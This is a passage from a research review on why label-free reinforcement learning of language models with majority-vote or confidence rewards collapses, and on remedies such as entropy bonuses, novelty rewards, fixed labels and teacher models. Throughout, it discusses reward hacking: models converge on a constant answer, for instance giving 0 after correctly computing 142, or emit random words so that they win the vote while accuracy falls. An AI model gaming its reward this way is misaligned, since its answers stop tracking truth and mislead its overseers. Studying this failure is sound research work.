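An ordinary version of this network collapsed as the theory predicts. With one starting network, none of six runs collapsed when trained on 16 problems, but all six did when trained on 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the network less certain, increased the number of collapsed runs from 29 of 42 to 34 and then 37.

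Swapping the two halves of the input always reverses the correct answer, and Ding used this to remove the shared direction. The modified network processes both orders and subtracts one output from the other, which cancels anything that raises both outputs equally. None of its 168 runs collapsed. Ding then restored a shared direction by adding a trainable bias of adjustable strength. At the weakest setting, 132 of 168 runs collapsed, and at the two stronger settings, 335 of 336 did.

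The network's design partly determines the result without the bias. If the modified network answers plus to an input, it must answer minus to the swapped input, so it can't give the same answer to every possible input. The runs with the bias are more informative, because the bias allowed a constant answer without forcing one, and the network nearly always ended up giving one.

The theory was much worse at predicting individual outcomes. Ding used measurements of the initial network to predict whether most runs in each setting would collapse. These predictions were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The measurements ranked the risk well but underestimated it. In 43 cases, Ding predicted stability but most runs collapsed, and the reverse happened only once.

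The prediction failed most clearly for an ordinary network that started out very confident. Its predicted growth of the shared shift was zero to three decimal places, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Changes in the couplings during training don't explain these collapses, because this network's couplings changed much less than those of some other networks. In one of those, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass through the data. Ding suggests that other shared directions or an uneven mix of initial answers may have contributed, but did not test these causes separately.

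### Balanced answers and chance accuracy

If all the answers become the same, a natural fix is to reward variety across problems. Ding adds a bonus for pooled answer entropy, $\beta H(\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability of plus over the batch and $H$ is the entropy. The bonus has no effect on training when the answers are evenly split, but pushes them back towards an even split when they tilt to one side. According to the theory, any $\beta$ above one half stops the shared shift from growing, whatever the model's confidence.

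In the simplified model, when $\beta$ was at least one half, no run with up to 8,192 problems collapsed, and accuracy stayed near its starting level.

In the Transformer, a large enough bonus prevented collapse to a single answer but did not preserve accuracy. Without the bonus, 7 of 8 runs collapsed. With a weight of 0.25, 2 of 8 did, and with weights of 0.5 to 2, none of 24 did. Those 24 runs ended with confident, nearly balanced answers, but their accuracy fell from 82% before this training to chance. The answers followed some other rule, and no simple feature of the input matched them more than 58% of the time.

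The bonus only opposes a push that moves all the answers the same way. A real network has many other shared directions. Some of them push half of the problems towards plus and the other half towards minus, based on something irrelevant to the task. These keep the pooled answers balanced, so the bonus doesn't oppose them. Once the bonus has blocked the strongest direction, the next strongest can grow in the same way.

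A model can therefore collapse even when its pooled answer entropy is high. The network's pooled entropy resembled that of a model that had only sharpened its own answer to each problem, but sharpening would have left accuracy at about 82% or higher.

### What the reward leaves open

A majority-vote reward determines which outputs score well, and the parameters that the problems share largely determine which of those outputs the model reaches. Reward exploitation correctly predicts that the rollouts will come to agree at the expense of correctness, but by itself it doesn't predict that the model will give the same answer to every problem, or which answer that will be. Both depend on the size of the training set, the model's initial confidence and how easily training can shift many answers at once.

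General diversity loss explains these results less well. If training repeatedly on preferred outputs caused the damage, the run that trained on the same 32 problems 600 times should have been damaged most, but it was one of the stable runs. It may have lost diversity only on its training problems, but we would then also need to explain how the loss spreads to other problems. Shared parameters are the obvious candidate.

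Ding's model covers only final answers, so it can't explain why one collapsed model wrote random words before its answer while another wrote correct physics. It also doesn't cover every kind of damage from training on many problems. When He and colleagues fixed the votes on 1,024 problems before training, accuracy on other problems still fell to zero, even though a race of this kind can't happen when the votes are fixed.

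### Evidence from pretrained models

Ding did not test a pretrained language model, but Hwang and Hwang (2026) ran an experiment close to the missing one in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter from ten options, rewarding agreement among its answers. The model ended up giving the same letter for most of the questions, including some for which it had originally favoured a different letter.

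That happened with 64 questions, whereas He and colleagues' run on 128 problems was stable. A plausible reason, based on Ding's theory, is that all the questions used the same ten letters, so a small change that makes one letter more likely affects every question.

Hwang and Hwang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 free-form mathematics problems, chosen so that the most common answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without any measure against collapse, at least 95% of the samples gave the same answer on 66% to 79% of the problems they counted. Accuracy with one attempt still rose from 35.4% to 48.1%, so the model can't have converged on the same answer for every problem. The two experiments used different models and neither varied the number of problems, so the comparison only suggests that the answer format matters.

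Measurements taken before training can also help predict which answer a pretrained model will settle on for each question. Hwang and colleagues measured how updates to some answers would change the others in three models. Forecasts based on these measurements beat a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, even when up to 64 questions shared the trained parameters. This is more encouraging than Ding's results with the Transformer, but predicting the winning answer to a multiple-choice question is different from predicting whether a long run on thousands of problems will collapse.

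Problems seem to be much more strongly coupled in a pretrained model than in Ding's worked example. Wilson and colleagues found that a small update on a problem's own rollouts changed the model's output on that problem only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as an update on another problem did. In Ding's model with a coupling of 0.1, the ratio would be about 100. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because Wilson and colleagues measured all changes in the output, including better reasoning or formatting, not just movement towards a common answer.

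Wrong votes in the same batch mostly cancelled out. Wilson and colleagues also compared the errors from different steps. Over nine early steps, the errors had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 would mean the same direction, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the correct signal. The errors therefore built up slightly faster than unrelated ones would. This could be the start of a slowly growing shared shift, but nine steps are too few to tell.

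## What happens when diversity is restored or the reward is changed

The two explanations imply different remedies. If a loss of diversity causes the collapse, training that keeps the outputs varied should prevent it, even with the same reward. If reward exploitation causes it, extra variety should at best slow it down, and a lasting remedy would have to change what earns the reward or stop the model from influencing its own labels. Researchers have tried both kinds of remedy, mostly to get better models, but their runs also help test the cause. Most of these runs are short, so it is hard to tell whether a remedy prevents the collapse or only delays it.

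### Tuning the training settings

He and colleagues varied four settings one at a time. Their default was a temperature of 1.0, one update per batch of 64 problems, no KL penalty and eight rollouts per problem. These are the results for the majority vote on DAPO:

| Setting | Changed to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6 or 0.8 | Fast sharpening, unstable label accuracy |
| Temperature | 1.2 | Stable for longer, lower peak accuracy |
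| Problems per update | 1 | Collapse within 20 steps |
| KL penalty | 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later, more variable training |
| Rollouts | 16 | Collapse within 220 steps |
| Rollouts | 32 | Collapse within 180 steps |

The temperature result fits general diversity loss best, since a higher temperature makes the rollouts more varied. But a higher temperature also makes agreement harder to reach, so reward exploitation predicts a delay as well.

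Larger rollout groups, however, collapsed sooner, even though they are less likely to miss a rare correct solution and so should help to preserve it. He and colleagues think that more rollouts strengthen the majority signal. Another possible reason is that small groups stop providing a signal earlier. If a model gives its favourite answer 95% of the time, a group of eight is unanimous in 66% of cases and produces no update. A group of 32 is unanimous in only 19%, so training continues on questions where the model almost always gives the same answer.

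Using one problem per update splits each batch into 64 updates, and the later ones rely on votes from an older version of the model. He and colleagues blame these outdated rewards for the fast collapse. But 20 steps then contain up to 1,280 updates, so the extra training could explain part of the collapse.

A strong KL penalty would preserve both the starting model's diversity and its answers, so even if it had prevented collapse, the result would have fitted either explanation. At 0.005, the penalty is also too weak to have much effect.

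Combining the most stable settings only postponed the collapse to around step 1,000. None of these runs used an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that directly favours spread-out token probabilities, so the tuning study is a weak test of whether restoring diversity would help.

### Rewarding varied reasoning

A stronger test comes from Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*. Their method, EVOL-RL, keeps the majority vote and adds a reward for reasoning that differs from the other rollouts. A separate model turns the reasoning in each rollout into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. The novelty of rollout $i$ is

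$$u_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar s_i + m_i),$$

where $\bar s_i$ is its average similarity to the rollouts on the same side of the vote and $m_i$ its highest similarity to any other rollout. The method rescales novelty to run from 0 to 1 on each side, which gives $\tilde u_i$, and pays

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{for a majority answer,} \\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{for any other valid answer,} \\ -1 & \text{for an invalid answer.} \end{cases}$$

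A majority answer always gets a higher reward than a minority one, so novelty only affects how rollouts rank within each group. EVOL-RL also includes an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.003, and it raises the upper clipping limit from the usual 20% to 28% so that rare tokens can gain more probability in one step.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 500 problems in MATH500 without labels and removed the components in turn. The table gives single-attempt accuracy and then pass@16, both as percentages.

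| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
| Majority vote | 10.0 / 28.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 |
| Vote, entropy bonus, wider clipping | 12.1 / 27.0 | 11.1 / 34.8 |
| Vote, novelty | 12.8 / 38.8 | 12.5 / 37.4 |
| Vote, novelty, entropy bonus | 12.2 / 31.8 | 11.4 / 31.3 |
| Vote, novelty, wider clipping | 18.3 / 38.5 | 14.7 / 34.3 |
| All components | 19.0 / 43.2 | 16.1 / 41.9 |

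The entropy bonus contributed less than the other two components here, and without wider clipping it did some harm. It mattered more in training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. There, the vote with the bonus and wider clipping reached 15.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 4.6% for the plain vote and 17.1% for the full method. In the same setting, removing only the bonus from the full method lowered accuracy to 6.6%, while removing both the bonus and the wider clipping lowered it only to 9.2%. Either the components interact in complicated ways or the results vary a lot between runs.

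The best evidence that diversity matters comes from questions on which the majority answer was wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of these questions with at least one correct rollout fell from 46.6% to 34.4% over 180 steps under the plain vote, but stayed near 50% under EVOL-RL. The accuracy of the majority answer on AIME 2025 also kept rising under EVOL-RL after it had levelled off under the plain vote. A wrong majority answer can be corrected only if the right answer still appears among the rollouts, so narrowing seems to make later labels worse than they could be.

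However, the plain vote did not collapse in these experiments. Its accuracy with one attempt mostly rose and then levelled off. The clearest exception was the model trained on AIME 2024, whose accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 5.5% to 4.6%. EVOL-RL therefore shows that more diversity can raise accuracy above the level where the plain vote stalls, but it hasn't yet been tested in a run where the model would otherwise end up giving the same answer to every question.

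Much of EVOL-RL's benefit also appears when the reward is correct. With the MATH training set, EVOL-RL beat the plain vote on AIME 2024 by 8.6 percentage points with one attempt. Adding the same components to ground-truth training raised accuracy by 8.5 points. On AIME 2025, the gains were 10.7 and 7.1 points, respectively. So the method seems mainly to repair the narrowing that GRPO causes under any reward.

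The EVOL-RL reward does not rule out a constant answer. If every rollout answers 1, the plain vote provides no further signal, but novelty still spreads the rewards between 0.5 and 1. Training would then keep favouring unusual text before the constant answer, much like the random words that the collapsed DAPO model wrote. Zhou and colleagues checked that rewording a solution adds little novelty, but this check did not cover gibberish. Reworded solutions had an average similarity of 0.83 to the originals, compared with 0.68 between separate solutions to the same problem.

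Their theoretical argument has the same gap. In an idealised setting, they prove that a small bonus for variety keeps every correct way of solving a problem in use. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus and $D_{\max}$ the largest possible dissimilarity between two responses, the condition is

$$\lambda < \frac{1}{2D_{\max}}.$$

Moving probability from a wrong response to a correct one raises the reward by 1 and lowers the variety term by at most $2\lambda D_{\max}$, so under this condition it always increases the objective. But the proof depends on the reward identifying correct answers. If the reward identifies a fixed majority answer instead, the same argument shows that the model will reach that answer in every available way, even when the answer is wrong.

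Too much variety lowers accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues made the novelty reward four times as strong, so that an unusual minority answer could outscore a majority one, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 79.8% to 36.4%, well below the untrained model's 67.4%. Accuracy also fell, to chance level, in Ding's small Transformer with a bonus that kept its pooled answers balanced.

### Labels that the model cannot change

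Shafayat and colleagues tried a very simple remedy on the reward side. Before training, they took a majority vote over Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to each DAPO problem and stored the winning answers as labels. They then trained the model to match these labels. This was much more stable than taking the vote during training, and accuracy was comparable.

Using stored labels lowers the reward for a constant answer but doesn't make the initial labels better, since they contain all the starting model's mistakes. If 2% of the stored labels are 1, a model that always answers 1 gets an average reward of 0.02, compared with 1 under a live vote. Reward exploitation therefore predicts that fixed labels will prevent the collapse into a constant answer. General diversity loss predicts continued damage, because the model is still training on its own preferred answers.

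A weakness of the comparison is that fixed labels may also preserve diversity. As the model changes, it will sometimes come to prefer a different answer from the stored one. Training then rewards a less common answer, which spreads the probabilities out again. Shafayat and colleagues compared accuracy but not diversity, so their result can't rule out this effect.

Fixed votes did not prevent collapse in the 1,024-question run by He and colleagues, but that run also reused its rollouts, whereas Shafayat and colleagues sampled new ones. Training repeatedly on old outputs may separately damage the model, which would also fit the fast collapse with one problem per update.

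### Labels from another question or another model

*Co-rewarding* describes two less drastic ways to separate a model from its labels. In the first, Qwen3-32B rewrites each training problem with new wording and a new setting but the same answer. The model being trained answers both problems, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. In the second, the labels come from a *teacher*, a slowly updated copy whose parameters are a running average of those of the model being trained. The teacher writes eight rollouts for each problem, and their majority answer is the label. A third version combines the two.

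The reward exploitation explanation predicts that models will exploit the first version more easily, because a model that answers 0 to both the original and the rewritten problem gets the full reward immediately. In the second version, answering 0 gets very little reward until the teacher has also learned to do it.

The results match this prediction. The first version was stable on the 7,500 MATH problems but collapsed on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,100 English-language DAPO problems. The second version was stable on both. The plain vote, self-certainty and negative token entropy collapsed on both. The KL penalty can't explain the difference between the two versions, because it was stronger in the first (0.005) than in the second (0.001). After training on DAPO-14k, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 64.1% of GSM8K problems with the plain vote, 75.9% with the first version and 91.9% with the second.

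An ablation suggests that exchanging labels matters little even where the first version is stable. Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on MATH, scored 93.7% on GSM8K with the first version and 93.5% with a plain vote on the original and rewritten problems together. It scored 89.8% when trained on the original problems alone, so most of the first version's gain seems to come from the additional problems.

*Co-rewarding* includes a second test of labels that the model can't influence. Label accuracy stayed nearly flat with a teacher that never changed, improved steadily with the slowly updated teacher, and rose briefly before falling almost to zero under the plain vote. Freezing the labels was enough to avoid the collapse in these runs, and updating them slowly let the model benefit from its own progress.

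It is unclear whether the updated teacher prevents the collapse or only delays it. The DAPO-14k runs lasted 300 to 330 steps, about three passes through the problems. Under the published schedule, the starting model still makes up about 22% of the teacher's parameters after 300 steps. In a longer run, that share would shrink and the teacher could slowly learn a bad behavior, so that a constant answer would again earn the full reward.

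These remedies did not always increase diversity. *Co-rewarding* also adapted models to an AMC test set with 83 problems. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.8% with the first version and 44.4% with the plain vote, but the first version solved fewer problems at least once in 64 attempts (61, compared with 71). For Qwen3-8B-Base, the two methods differed by only one problem solved. Average accuracy can evidently improve without a wider range of successful solutions, although neither model had collapsed in this test.

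### Easier problems

Shafayat and colleagues also kept the live vote but changed the problems. They selected the easiest third of DAPO in two ways, by how often the starting model was correct and by how often its rollouts agreed. The second method needs no answer key. On both subsets, training stayed stable for three passes, and accuracy was comparable to that of ground-truth training on the full set. The result held for Qwen3-14B-Base, even though the smaller model had selected the problems.

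Three passes through a third of the problems take roughly 1,090 steps, about as many as one pass through all of them. On the full set, accuracy had peaked by step 600. Training on the easier problems therefore delayed the collapse considerably, but Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that it could still happen with more training.

The stable run is hard to interpret because the vote reward soon settled at around 0.9. When 29 of 32 rollouts agree, the average size of an RLOO advantage is 0.18, compared with 0.52 when the group is evenly split. The training signal was therefore much weaker, so the model may simply have changed less, as Shafayat and colleagues themselves suggest. The model also had little to gain from exploiting the reward, because a constant answer could raise it by only 0.1.

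The easy problems also had more accurate votes, and the model was more confident in its answers from the start. The smaller number of problems is a less likely cause, since He and colleagues saw collapses on random DAPO subsets with as few as 512 problems, though with a different model. The result is evidence against the simplest form of general diversity loss, because rollouts on these problems agreed more than usual throughout training and this did not hurt accuracy.

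A useful control would be to train on hard problems where the rollouts agree just as strongly, but on a wrong answer. The reward would again start high and the training signal would be weak. If that run also stayed stable for 1,090 steps, the weak signal would be the better explanation. If it collapsed, the accuracy of the votes would matter more.

### Comparing rewards at the same entropy

In all these experiments, a remedy that changes the reward may also change diversity, and the novelty bonus changes both by design. An experiment that varies the reward while holding diversity constant is still missing.

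*Co-rewarding* gives an example of how different the outputs can look without such a control. The problem is to find the sum of the numerator and denominator of a nested fraction. The model trained on majority votes correctly works out 142 and then gives 0 as its final answer. The model trained on negative token entropy repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. These outputs look like reward exploitation, but general diversity loss could also explain the difference if one model had lost more diversity than the other.

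Researchers could test this by training the same model four times on the same DAPO problems, each time with a different reward: majority vote, the probability of the response, its average log-probability or ground truth. At every step, they would adjust the weight of an entropy bonus so that token entropy followed the same curve in all four runs, then compare response length, repetition, pooled answer entropy and held-out accuracy. If reward exploitation causes the collapse, each intrinsic reward should still produce its own kind of bad output at equal entropy, whereas if general diversity loss causes it, all four runs should produce similar outputs. The runs should continue well past 1,000 steps, since the most stable run in the tuning study lasted that long.

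Experiments should match both token entropy and the variety of reasoning among rollouts for the same question, which can be measured with, for example, the similarity measure from EVOL-RL. Random words before a constant answer would keep token entropy high even if the reasoning did not vary. If the reward is negative token entropy, an entropy bonus partly cancels it, so a run with matched entropy may just have a weaker reward. For confidence rewards like this, it would be better to leave training unchanged and compare saved models from different runs that happen to have the same entropy.

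An experiment that takes less compute would combine the two remedies in four majority-vote runs, using live or fixed labels, each with and without an entropy bonus. If the runs with live labels led to a constant answer even with the bonus, and the runs with fixed labels stayed stable even without it, the cause of collapse would be the model's influence on its own labels. If both runs without the bonus collapsed and both runs with it stayed stable, the cause would be the loss of diversity.
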